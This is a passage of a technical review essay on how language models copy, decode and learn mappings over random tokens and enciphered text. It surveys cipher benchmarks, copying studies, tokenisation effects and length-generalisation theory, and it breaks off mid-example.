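Random letters will mostly break into tokens of one to three letters, because Pythia's vocabulary contains few of the possible longer strings. There are 456,976 (26⁴) possible strings of four lowercase letters, and Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens would cover only 11% of them even if every token were a different four-letter string. The actual share is lower because much of the vocabulary consists of other things, such as whole words, punctuation and foreign scripts. Letters drawn with equal probability don't produce tokens with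 equal probability, because some strings are in the vocabulary and others are not.

The same letters can also become different tokens in different places. Suppose a tokeniser has learned three joins, in this order: t with h, th with e, and e with x. It splits the string "hexq" into three tokens:

`h | ex | q`

If a t happens to come before the string, the tokeniser joins t and h first and then adds the e:

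`the | x | q`

Although "hexq" is spelled the same both times, the model receives two token sequences that share only the final q. A lookup rule that searches for the token h finds no match in the second. The two splits often agree again after a few letters, so the mismatch affects short strings most.

Ciphers make the difficulty worse, because the model may receive the plaintext "the" as one token and its ciphertext as two or three. To match the letters, the model must have learned how each token is spelled. Errors on such a prompt could therefore come from a failure to spell the tokens rather than a failure to decode the cipher.

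Putting spaces between the letters, as in the cipher prompt at the start, usually makes each letter a separate token, so it is a fairer test of whether a model can look letters up. But long runs of single letters are unusual on the web, so the format becomes unfamiliar as well as the content. If a model does worse on random letters than on random words, the researcher has to rule out how the text is split into tokens and how rare those tokens are as causes before attributing the difference to the rule.

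### When memory pushes the other way

Reversed labels are a harder test than random tokens, because a model's stored associations then favour the wrong answer instead of just being unhelpful. In September 2026, Wen and colleagues reported a test using eight sets of texts labelled by sentiment or topic, with between 24 and 100 swapped-label examples in each prompt. They found that models moved back and forth between following the examples and following stored associations. They compared the probabilities of the two possible labels, so a model could not fail merely by answering in the wrong format.

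The experiments tested OLMo3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and models from Apertus, another openly released family, with 8 and 70 billion. On IMDB film reviews, the smaller models consistently kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while the larger ones often followed the reversed examples. With correct labels, the models' accuracy was stable throughout training, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown the changes.

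The changes were also not simple noise between training steps. When Wen and colleagues trained a saved copy for one more step, its answers hardly changed. Averaging the weights of five copies reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that recent training data helps determine which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they continued training OLMo3-32B on data chosen to favour one method or the other, and the model's behaviour on one of their tests settled in the intended direction.

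A model switched between following its examples and relying on memory at different times for different tasks. Across saved copies of the model, the correlation between performance on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic tasks it was close to zero. The correlation was strong when the second set only paraphrased the texts in the first. A copy that follows its examples on one task may therefore rely on memory on another, so success on random tokens doesn't guarantee that a model will follow examples that contradict what it has memorised.

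Wen and colleagues also ran tests in which copying gave the wrong answer. In one, the answer to every example problem was 83 but the next problem had a different answer, so a model that repeated 83 was following the prompt without solving the problem. Tests of literal copying on random tokens can't reveal this weakness, because repeating the token is always right. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a similar contrast. In its prompts, copying a similar example gives one answer and applying the mappings they contain gives another, and the paper compares the scores of the two answers at every checkpoint.

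Niu and colleagues' results suggest that performance on random tokens can also fluctuate during training. Their models' scores on word content and on copying with gaps rose and fell, with the easier and harder versions of each task peaking and dipping at the same training steps. The difference between the versions stabilised, but the scores did not. A single checkpoint is therefore a better guide to which random-token tasks are hard than to how well the model will do on them later in training.

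## Tests that encrypt real language instead of using random text

A model can do little with random tokens except copy them or track their positions. Judging whether a product review is favourable takes meaningful text, but then the model can rely on what it has memorised. Several groups have therefore encrypted real sentences, which preserves the content but makes the model work out what the symbols stand for. The role of memorised statistics differs between these tests. In some they can mislead the model, and one kind of test is impossible to solve without them.

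### Reviews with swapped words

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *ICL CIPHERS*, took four ordinary test sets and swapped some of the words (strictly, tokens) for other words. In the main condition, the mapping was one-to-one and stayed the same throughout the prompt. In the control condition, each occurrence of a word got a fresh random replacement. An invented example shows the difference:

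| Original review | Consistent mapping | Fresh replacements | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| great sound, great price | window sound, window price | carpet sound, Tuesday price | positive |
| awful charger | pencil charger | river charger | negative |
| great lamp | window lamp | garlic lamp | ? |

Under the consistent mapping, a model can learn from the first review that "window" goes with praise and label the last review positive, but with fresh replacements, nothing in the prompt shows whether "garlic" goes with praise.

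The words left unchanged often give the answer away, so a high score under the consistent mapping would prove little by itself. Comparing it with the score under the inconsistent one controls for this, because both conditions replace the same words and the unchanged ones help equally in each. The mapping is random, so the model can't have memorised it. If the model does better under the consistent mapping, it must have used the consistency, which it could only have found in the prompt.

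To make the comparison fairer, Fang and colleagues swapped words only with others of similar frequency, because models handle rare tokens less well, as Niu and colleagues found. They also favoured examples that contained the replaced words from the test question, since a model can't learn a substitution that is missing from the examples.

With 20 examples from Amazon product reviews, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% under the consistent mapping and 64.7% in the control, where fresh replacements left no mapping to learn. With 50 examples, it scored 82.6% and 72.5%. The score under the consistent mapping rose by 10.3 points, but the control score also rose by 7.8 points, so only 2.5 points of the improvement are evidence of more learning from the mapping.

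The next table gives the gap between the two conditions, in percentage points, with 20 examples.

| Test set | Vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose the best of four endings) | 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
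| WinoGrande (decide whom a pronoun refers to) | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

All four models gained on both sets of reviews. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, OLMo and Gemma 2 gained practically nothing, and Llama gained between 0.5 and 3.4 points at every prompt length from 5 to 50 examples. OLMo's HellaSwag result is weak evidence about learning, because it scored 26% in both conditions, where guessing gives 25%, and a model that can't do a task can't show that it has learned a code. Gemma 2 scored above chance on HellaSwag, at 37%, but still gained nothing.

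The gap between the two conditions was about the same for Llama 3.1 70B as for the 8B version, though the larger model scored higher in both.

### What the gap measures

The gap shows that a model learned something from the prompt, but not that it decoded anything. In the example above, a model could link "window" to the label "positive" without connecting it with "great". This kind of lookup is easier when the examples are chosen to share words with the test question. It doesn't work on HellaSwag or WinoGrande, where the label only marks which option is right and no single word predicts it. That may be one reason the gains there were mostly small.

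Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B using the logit lens, a technique that reads next-token predictions from a model's intermediate layers. Just before a replaced word, the model at first ranked the original word above its substitute. After several occurrences of the substitution, the order reversed in the deeper layers. This trend did not appear under fresh replacements. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was starting to understand the cipher, though they call the evidence weak. A simpler explanation is that repeating any word in a prompt makes it more probable, and only the consistent mapping reliably repeats the same substitute.

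Linking words to labels would not help on HellaSwag, so Qwen's gain of 9.5 points there needs another explanation. One possibility is repetition within a question. If the correct ending repeats a word from the opening, the repetition remains after a consistent swap, and a model could use it without learning anything from the examples. A third condition could test this by giving each example its own consistent mapping, which would keep the repetition within a question but leave no shared code to learn from the other examples.

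A study from November 2026 shows how easily a shortcut can produce a gap like this. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, gave models sentences in an unnamed language with English translations, then asked about its grammar, such as whether numerals come before nouns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could name 80% of the languages from 16 sentence pairs. Shuffling the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences hardly affected the models' accuracy on the grammar questions. The models were evidently relying largely on what they had learned about the languages in training.

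Encrypting the unnamed language cut Luna's recognition rate to between 3% and 4%. The translations now affected the results, and with 128 pairs, shuffling them lowered the score of Google's Gemma 4 by 5.3 percentage points and that of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 by 6.1. But the models were largely using another shortcut, copying the grammar of the translations, rather than learning from the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the English translations with Japanese ones, which put the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly classified 74% of the languages without that word order as verb-final, compared with 15% when it saw no translations.

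### Likely and unlikely answers

A different approach keeps the cipher fixed and varies how predictable the answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on rot-13, which shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one.

The size of the shift mattered too. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common than a shift of 12 in text from the internet. The wrong answer was fluent English, which suggests that GPT-4 filled in what it could not decode with plausible text.

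These prompts stated the shift, so they tested whether a model could apply a known rule rather than infer one from examples. As with rare tokens, a model's expectations about likely text can outweigh the answer its procedure favours, especially when the decoding is uncertain. A drop in accuracy on unlikely text therefore suggests that the model's procedure is unreliable, but the model may still have one.

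In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) encrypted nonsense words as well as English ones, which links this design to tests on random text. They told GPT-4o the shift and let it reason in writing. The table shows how often it decoded a text without mistakes.

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

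The test used only 25 texts of each kind, but the differences are large. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised the encrypted forms of common words, particularly for a shift of 3, which appears most often online. Such memorisation can't easily explain the gaps of 40 and 36 points at the rarer shifts of 6 and 9.

In another of their tests, GPT-4o had to write out the full table of letter substitutions before answering. Almost all the tables were readable, and every readable one was correct. Yet with a shift of 3, GPT-4o got 80% of the English texts right and only 6% of the nonsense ones, averaged over encoding and decoding. It could write out the correct mapping but could not apply it reliably to unlikely strings.

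Familiar words did not always help. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately with a shift of 9, its character error rate was 56% on English and 50% on nonsense words. Perhaps GPT-4o produced other English words when its decoding was weak, as in the apocalypse example.

### From o1 to current models

McCoy and colleagues repeated their test in 2024 on o1, which scored 92% on the most likely answers and 47% on the least likely. It also used more hidden reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. On the most likely messages, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well, but on less likely ones it did worse with 12, the rarer shift. Training for reasoning had made the procedure much more reliable, but probability still affected its accuracy.

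Inferring the cipher from examples was harder. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) showed 18 models three messages with their encrypted versions, then asked them to decode a new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 45% over nine ciphers, followed by o1 with 41%. Claude decoded 83% of the rot-13 messages, but no model decoded more than 7.3% of those in the Vigenère cipher. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) also found that most models scored near zero on complex ciphers, even with examples.

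*CipherBank* counted an answer as wrong if even one character was wrong. A model that got each character right 99% of the time would decode only about 26% of messages of the average length, 134 characters. Models also often replaced words with synonyms, a sign that they had decoded part of the message and guessed the rest. When Li and colleagues added noise to 40 of the most predictable messages, Claude's score fell from 59% to 25%.

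Telling the models which cipher had been used raised the score of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by 32 points and Claude's by only 5. DeepSeek-R1 could evidently use several ciphers that it had failed to identify from the examples. A single score on a decoding test doesn't separate the ability to identify a cipher from the ability to use it.

Models have improved a great deal since then. As recently as September 2025, Shen and Smith showed GPT-5 failing to solve an English cryptogram. In April 2026, Sweigart's *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* found that even fast versions of current models could read a rot-13 message without being told it was encrypted. *CryptanalysisBench*, a 2026 test that includes modern ciphers, classes Vigenère as a toy problem.

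Current models have also solved historical ciphers. An engineer used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher, in six hours, an 1809 military message that Napoleon had ordered written in code (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, 2026). The model worked from one blurry scan and had to transcribe the marks as well as break the code (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*, 2026). In *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, Jaff (2026) reports that Anthropic's model took 44 minutes to solve a puzzle of 64 numbers that readers had failed to solve for some 370 years. The main clue was in the surrounding book, so solving the puzzle took more than undoing a substitution.

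These successes don't show whether the probability effect has disappeared. The hidden messages all made sense, so a solver could keep trying ideas until readable text appeared. Repeating the comparison of likely and unlikely answers on a current model would settle the question, if the messages were hard enough to cause some errors.

### Decoding without pairs

In all the tests so far, the prompt included examples, translations or a stated rule, or the cipher was familiar. A solver can also break an unknown substitution cipher from the ciphertext alone, if there is enough of it. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) trained a model that has to do something like this for every text it reads.

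Huang and colleagues drew new random vectors (lists of numbers) for the tokens in every training sequence, instead of letting the model learn one fixed vector for each token. The letter e had the same vector throughout a sequence, but a different one in the next. The vectors therefore indicated which symbols in a sequence were the same, but not which letters they were. To such a model, "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" are the same text, because a one-to-one mapping of letters turns one into the other.

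The model could still learn how English behaves, such as how often the commonest letter appears and what tends to follow it. To use this knowledge, it had to work out from each text which symbol played which role. If π is a possible key, as before, and π⁻¹ decodes with it, then the ideal prediction is:

P(next symbol | text so far) = Σ P(π | text so far) × P_English(π⁻¹(next symbol) | π⁻¹(text so far))

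The formula sums over all possible keys. For each key, it decodes the text so far, calculates how likely the next decoded letter would be in English, and weights this prediction by the probability that the key is correct. By Bayes' rule, if all keys are equally likely at the start, that probability is proportional to how likely the decoded text is as English. A key that turns the text into "the quick" gets far more weight than one that turns it into "xqz jvfpk".

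Suppose a language has only two letters, e and z, which make up 80% and 20% of its text and occur independently. The ciphertext is:

`k k q k`

If k stands for e, the probability of this text is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%. If k stands for z, it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.6%. The first key is 16 times more likely, so it has a probability of 94% after only four letters.

Now suppose that both letters are equally common. Each key gives the text a probability of 1/16, and the two keys remain equally likely however long the text is. Similarly, with 26 uniformly random letters, every key gives a text of n letters a probability of (1/26)ⁿ. A solver therefore can't learn anything about the key from the ciphertext, and can't decode letters correctly more than 1 time in 26 on average.

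Shannon's rough estimate of how much ciphertext a solver needs is the information in the key, about 88 bits here, divided by the number of bits that the statistics of the language save per letter. By the figures given earlier, letter frequencies save 0.56 bits per letter of English, so a solver that used only these would need about 160 letters. A solver that also used the preceding letter would save 1.14 bits per letter and need about 80. Uniformly random letters save nothing, so no amount of ciphertext is enough. Any correct method for this task must therefore use the statistics of English, which a test with random letters is meant to exclude.

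Huang and colleagues tested whether their model had inferred the keys. They froze the model and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the true letter behind each symbol from the model's internal state at that position. They then encrypted English with new keys and took the majority vote of the probe's predictions for each symbol over the last 100 characters of a 512-character sequence. Over 1,000 sequences, the resulting keys had an average precision of 99.6%. The probe supplied the names of the letters, but its input came from only one position at a time, so the evidence from the rest of the text must have come through the model.

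Not knowing the letters in advance left the model modestly more uncertain at the end of a sequence: after 511 characters, it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely characters, compared with 2 for an ordinary model. Huang and colleagues also proved that the ideal version of such a model approaches the accuracy of one that knows the symbols, but the text length that guarantees this grows roughly in proportion to the number of different symbols. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, their trained model improved much more slowly, since many tokens appeared at most once in a sequence.

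This model would be unable to decode random text but could still copy it. Repeating a random string only requires recognising that two symbols are the same, which the design guarantees. On artificial symbol-manipulation tasks, the model was on average four times as accurate as an ordinary one. It could therefore do very well on one random-text test and score at chance on another.

### Languages in disguise

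In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) encrypted well-known languages to study how models learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt. French became "Gerestal", for example. They needed a cipher that models could not break. They replaced vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants so that the result looked like a natural language.

To check how well the encryption hid the original text, the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to break it. They gave it encrypted text in French, Hindi, Polish, Telugu or Turkish, along with example translations and a word list, and told it to guess the language, work out the cipher, decode the text and translate it. It failed almost completely on the 150 texts tested. It usually guessed that the language was English, and although it often recognised Polish, it still could not decode it. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the original text, its decoding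 scored below 5 in every language.

The model's English translations were better than its decoding, but only because of the word list and examples. The translations scored 36 on another 100-point scale with this help and 23 without it. The score was 42 when the model translated without trying to decode, and 61 when the text was not encrypted.

GPT-5.1 failed where a model with 150 million parameters had succeeded three years earlier, but the smaller model was trained on a newly scrambled alphabet in every sequence and read one character at a time. GPT-5.1 had no such training, and encrypted words tend to break into unfamiliar tokens. Bafna and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 with default settings, and they accept that more text, better prompts or special training might change the result. Their test shows that GPT-5.1 was not decoding the languages in their experiments, but it doesn't show that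 large models can't learn to do so.

GPT-6 Astra's success with the Napoleonic message suggests that this kind of disguise may not work on future models. Researchers who rely on it will have to check it again for each new model, as Zhang and colleagues did. An early version of their cipher only rearranged each language's own letters, and Qwen3.6 still recognised some languages by their accented characters.

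### Which question each design answers

The designs differ mainly in what the prompt reveals about the mapping and in whether the statistics of language can help.

| Design | What the prompt reveals | Statistics of the language | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters with pairs | Parts of the mapping | Cannot help | Can the model learn and apply a mapping without help from language? |
| Consistent or random word swaps | Labelled examples that use the mapping | Help about equally in both conditions | Does the model gain anything from a new mapping being consistent? |
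| Likely or unlikely answers | The rule itself | Help in one condition and mislead in the other | How reliably does the model apply a rule that it knows? |
| Ciphertext without pairs | Only the ciphertext | Necessary | Can the model infer a mapping from the structure of a language? |
| Disguised languages | Translations or word lists | Hidden unless the model breaks the cipher | Can the model learn about a language that it does not recognise? |

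If the prompt contains enough pairs, a model that scores at chance on random letters has not learned to use them. But no model could beat chance on random letters when the prompt contains only ciphertext.

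## Copying tasks where success on random text does not carry over

Uniformly random letters are harder to copy than ordinary text in one way, because knowledge of English doesn't help predict them. They are easier in another, because a random string of a few hundred letters almost never contains the same five-letter sequence twice. A model that keeps its place by matching the last five letters will therefore nearly always find exactly one match. Ordinary text repeats many words and phrases, so a model that copies random letters almost perfectly with this rule can still lose its place in an ordinary paragraph.

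### Copying by matching the last few letters

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, studied a simple version of the task, in which a model reads a string followed by a marker and then writes the string out again. They describe a procedure that extends the lookup rule from one symbol to n:

1. For every letter in the source, record the n letters before it.
2. Copy the first n letters by counting from the start.
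3. Find the last n letters written so far in the source, and write the letter that follows them there.
4. Repeat step 3 until the end.

Suppose the source is:

`g r o w n b r o o k`

With n = 2, the procedure copies g and r by position, looks up "g r" and writes o. The last two letters are now "r o", which appears in the source once before w and once before o, so the procedure has to guess. With n = 3, it looks up "g r o" and finds only w.

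Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can carry out this procedure with an error rate below the probability that the string contains a repeated n-gram. For a string of L letters drawn uniformly from an alphabet of D, that probability is less than L²D^(−n), because there are fewer than L² pairs of positions and the n-grams at any two positions match with probability D^(−n).

For 300 random letters from the English alphabet, L² is 90,000. The bound is therefore 90,000 ÷ 456,976, or about 0.20, for n = 4, and about 0.008 for n = 5. The true probabilities are about half as large, since L² counts each pair of positions twice. Each extra letter in the match divides the bound by 26, so a string about five times longer has the same risk of error. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't establish that training will find them.

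In English text, the sequence " the " (five characters, counting both spaces) often occurs several times in 300 characters, and almost any letter can follow it. To copy such text, a model has to choose between several earlier matches, which is rarely necessary with random strings.

### Repeats that random strings seldom contain

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers of about 160 million parameters on uniformly random strings of up to 50 letters, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. A copy counted as correct only if every letter was right. The best transformer was almost perfect even at 1,000 letters. Some of its attention heads could attend only to the last few tokens, while the rest could attend to the full context but had no information about position. This design is well suited to matching n-grams. Transformers with RoPE, a position encoding common in current language models,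 were much less accurate on the longer strings.

To find out which rule the best transformer had learned, the researchers planted a second copy of an n-gram in each random string, usually with a different letter after it. Repeats of up to four letters barely affected accuracy, but it began to fall at five letters. The model behaved much like a program that matches exactly five letters.

The model's training strings rarely required anything better than a five-letter rule, because the chance that a random 50-letter string repeats a five-letter sequence is at most 0.0002. Longer random strings rarely expose the weakness either, because about 96% of random 1,000-letter strings contain no such repeat and a five-letter rule copies them correctly. The model therefore passed a test on strings 20 times longer than any in its training, even though a single planted repeat could make its rule fail.

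Much larger models also have trouble with repeats. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* tested three of them on inputs of 1,000 tokens, each made by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then changing some tokens at random. All three copied less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that frontier models copy random strings almost perfectly but sometimes fail badly on long runs of one letter, either writing far too much or stopping early. On a string such as "aaaaaaaa", matching gives the next letter but not when to stop. The paper proposes a transformer that instead tracks how far each token is from the start of its copy, so it can retrieve tokens by position.

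### Natural, shuffled and random text

Jelassi and colleagues also compared transformers with state space models, which process a text in order and compress it into a memory of fixed size. These state space models can't reliably copy a random string that carries more information than their memory can hold. A string of 300 random letters carries 1,410 bits, at 4.70 bits per letter. English text of the same length carries far less, so a model that has learned the patterns of English could store it in fewer bits.

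The researchers also tested pretrained Pythia transformers with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and similarly sized models from Mamba, a state space family trained on the same text. Each prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. Even the smallest Pythia model copied long passages of web text much better than the largest Mamba model. Both families did worse when the words were shuffled, and the largest Mamba model scored zero on shuffled passages of 300 tokens.

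The Pythia models did much better on uniformly random letters than on shuffled words, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model copied the letters with almost 100% accuracy. Lack of help from English therefore can't be the whole reason for Pythia's decline. Shuffled text is probably harder because words such as "of" and "the" still recur, which creates several possible matches, but grammar no longer helps the model choose between them. Natural text has both the repeated words and the grammar, and random letters have neither. Jelassi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and differences in how the tokeniser splits letters and words may also have contributed.

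*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, November 2026) weakens one possible explanation for these results, that such models fail to copy because their memory is small. The paper studies linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and also compresses the text into a fixed-size memory. A single layer trained specifically to copy correctly predicted about 3,700 of 4,096 random tokens.

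Ordinary training on web text did not teach one linear-attention language model to copy a long passage. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the model a passage of 4,096 tokens and had it predict the same passage again. It got about 50% of tokens right, no better than without the first copy. After further training on copying, it got 99.8% right. But its accuracy on text it had not just read, where it had to rely on the statistics of language, fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

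These scores are not comparable with those of Jelassi and colleagues, because Lindqvist and Orvieto scored each token separately and supplied the correct preceding tokens. Still, the results show that a model with enough memory to copy can fail to do so because its training did too little to reinforce copying. In a sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair that had already appeared in the same context.

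### Looking to the right and to the left

In Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, the researchers varied repetition and direction separately. They gave models a string of random letters and digits, followed by a query symbol, and asked for the symbol beside it in the string. For example, the string might be:

`r k 4 m k 7 p`

| Task | Query | Answer to the right | Answer to the left |
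|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol that occurs once | 7 | p | k |
| First occurrence of a repeated symbol | k | 4 | r |
| Last occurrence of a repeated symbol | k | 7 | m |

They also asked models to copy strings forwards and backwards, with and without repeated symbols. The strings had 10 to 50 symbols, separated by spaces so that each was its own token. The models were Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion.

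Every model did better on rightward tasks than leftward ones, and on forward tasks than backward ones, at every length and with every style of prompt. This held even when the prompt contained only examples, so the models were not just misunderstanding words such as "left". The strings were the same for both directions, so the symbols can't explain the difference either.

Veitsman and colleagues attribute this bias to training on ordinary text, where predicting what follows an earlier word is useful far more often than recalling what came before it. The same bias could affect cipher tests. In the prompts of Korrapati and colleagues, decoding means looking to the right of a ciphertext letter. Encrypting with the same pairs would mean looking to the left, and a pre-trained model that decodes well might be much worse at it.

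### Which tasks should work at any length

Veitsman and colleagues compared their results with a theory of which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and still perform on longer ones. The theory uses a small programming language called C-RASP[pos], whose programs can check which symbol is at a position, look a fixed distance back, count earlier positions that meet a condition, and compare the counts. If a program in this language solves a task at every length, a transformer trained in a certain idealised way provably generalises to longer inputs on that task.

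A program can find what follows a unique symbol by checking which pairs of neighbours have occurred. It can also find the first occurrence of a repeated symbol by checking at each position whether the symbol appeared earlier. Finding the last occurrence is harder, because no position has access to later symbols, and counts made at the end of the string don't record order. Copying strings with repeated symbols is impossible because the information a program can carry from the first half of its input to the second grows only logarithmically with the length, while the information in an arbitrary string grows linearly.

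The theory predicts no difference between left and right. To check this, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each task, using strings of up to 100 symbols, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200.

| Task | Does a program exist? | Llama and Qwen, up to 50 symbols | GPT-2 after further training, 101 to 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the neighbour of a unique symbol | Yes | Fairly good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
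| Find the neighbour of a first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Find the neighbour of a last occurrence | No | Poor | Less accurate |
| Copy without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copy with repeats | No | Almost perfect forwards, worse backwards | Less accurate |

Further training largely removed the gap between left and right, so the gap came from the original training. The difficulty with repeats on longer strings remained, and according to the theory it comes from the architecture. The Llama and Qwen models fit the theory less well. They did badly on first occurrences, which a transformer can learn, and copied repeated symbols almost perfectly, which according to the theory should fail at greater lengths. Their scores on short strings depended more on pre-training than on what the architecture can learn.

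Later work supports the theory as a guide. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), models trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate on strings of up to 500 for tasks that C-RASP can express, and got steadily worse on the others. But *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) notes that the theory's guarantee assumes an idealised form of training in which ever longer inputs lead to the same underlying algorithm. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), the theory had also not established how long the training inputs must be or how many examples are enough.

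### Errors in scrambled Lorem Ipsum

Veitsman and colleagues tested whether repeats cause errors in longer texts using Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler. They shuffled the words and repeated some words and sentences to produce paragraphs of about 500 tokens. They had first checked that the models could copy paragraphs of similar length from recent research papers, and even the smaller models made no mistakes.

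The models made occasional errors on the scrambled text, and nearly all began at an ambiguous token, meaning one that was followed by a different token elsewhere in the paragraph. In one case, the source ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop. The model copied both words, but instead of the full stop it wrote "velit", which had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph, and went on to add a whole extra sentence.

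This is the error that a rule based on short matches would make. The evidence is a little weaker than it seems, because ambiguous tokens probably filled well over half of the positions. A typical paragraph had about 32 different ambiguous tokens and 40 unambiguous ones, and each ambiguous token must occur at least twice. Most errors would therefore have begun at ambiguous tokens even if they were random, but nearly all of them did, which is more than chance would explain.

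The research papers must have contained many repeated words too, but their grammar and meaning presumably helped the models choose the right continuation. If so, a model with a weak copying rule can still copy natural text perfectly, because its knowledge of the language makes up for the weakness. Tests on random letters can also miss this weakness, because random letters rarely trigger it.

The difference in direction also affected a practical task. Veitsman and colleagues generated lists of software changes, each labelled with a random seven-character code, and asked models to list them in the same order or in reverse. The Llama models were almost perfect in the original order but less accurate in reverse.

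### Formal tasks under a growing shift

Models can do more with meaningless symbols than copy them. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested nine formal tasks, such as deciding whether a string contains "abcabb", whether a path solves a maze, or whether the second half of a string is the first half reversed. Four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) each made 1.89 million predictions. The prompt examples always came from one probability distribution, while the test questions came from the same distribution or from four increasingly different ones.

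More examples generally helped, and average scores were highest with 50 to 100. With that many examples, the wording of the instructions mattered little. On most tasks, prompts with random words as instructions scored almost as well as prompts with proper instructions, so the models were evidently learning from the examples.

Accuracy fell as the test questions grew less like the examples, but by only about 0.6 percentage points per step on average. It fell by about 1.4 points per step when the models had to write out their reasoning and 0.4 when they saw only examples, though these figures varied a lot between tasks. Similar tasks gave very different results. The best average score was 94% for finding "abcabb" and 63% for checking maze solutions, although the same simple type of machine can solve both. The best average score for reversed strings was 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

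De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is real but fragile learning that picks up regularities in the prompt rather than the task itself. The results fit this view, but the shift differed between tasks. In the reversal task, where accuracy fell most steeply, the average string grew from 86 to 567 characters. In PARITY, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, the strings stayed at about 17 characters and only the order of the digits changed. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from longer inputs, less familiar patterns or both.

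PARITY also shows why length matters when judging a score. C-RASP[pos] cannot express it, and *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes it as a standard case where transformers fail on longer inputs. De Wynter's four models averaged 80% on it with 100 examples, but the strings never got longer, so the result is consistent with that failure. All four models are now old, and the study included no reasoning models. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to remain sensitive to such shifts.

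### Varying one thing at a time

A test with meaningless symbols can vary at least five things, and each can expose a different fault in a model's rule.

| What varies | How to keep the rest the same | A fault that it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | Swap common tokens for rare ones, one for one, so that repeats stay in place | The rule works only for tokens that the model has learned well |
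| Length | Use longer strings, but discard those with repeated sequences | The rule relies on a distance or position fixed in training |
| Repetition | Plant a second copy of a short sequence in strings of the same length | The rule matches only the last few tokens |
| Direction | Use the same strings, but ask for the symbol on the other side | The model can find what follows a symbol but not what precedes it |
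| Structure | Use the same strings, but ask a question that copying cannot answer, such as PARITY | The model can copy but not count or compute |

Researchers who make random strings longer can easily introduce repeated sequences without meaning to. Only about 1 in 400 random strings of 50 letters contains a repeated four-letter sequence, but about two in three strings of 1,000 letters do. If a model copies the short strings and fails on the long ones, either the length or the repeats could be responsible. Discarding the strings with repeats would leave about a third of the long ones, enough to test length by itself.

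## What the model's internal circuits add to the behavioural evidence

Researchers can choose strings that distinguish two copying rules only if they have thought of both. For example, Korrapati and colleagues' Vigenère model behaved as if it always went back 32 pairs, but its scores alone can't confirm this. Researchers can get further evidence from inside a model by recording which earlier tokens each attention head draws on, and by ablating a head (switching it off) to see what the model can no longer do. If the Vigenère model does go back a fixed distance, some of its heads should attend to the letters 63 and 64 tokens back even when the keyword has only 20 letters.

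### Two heads and one random string

Suppose a prompt contains these uniformly random letters:

`q f z m q`

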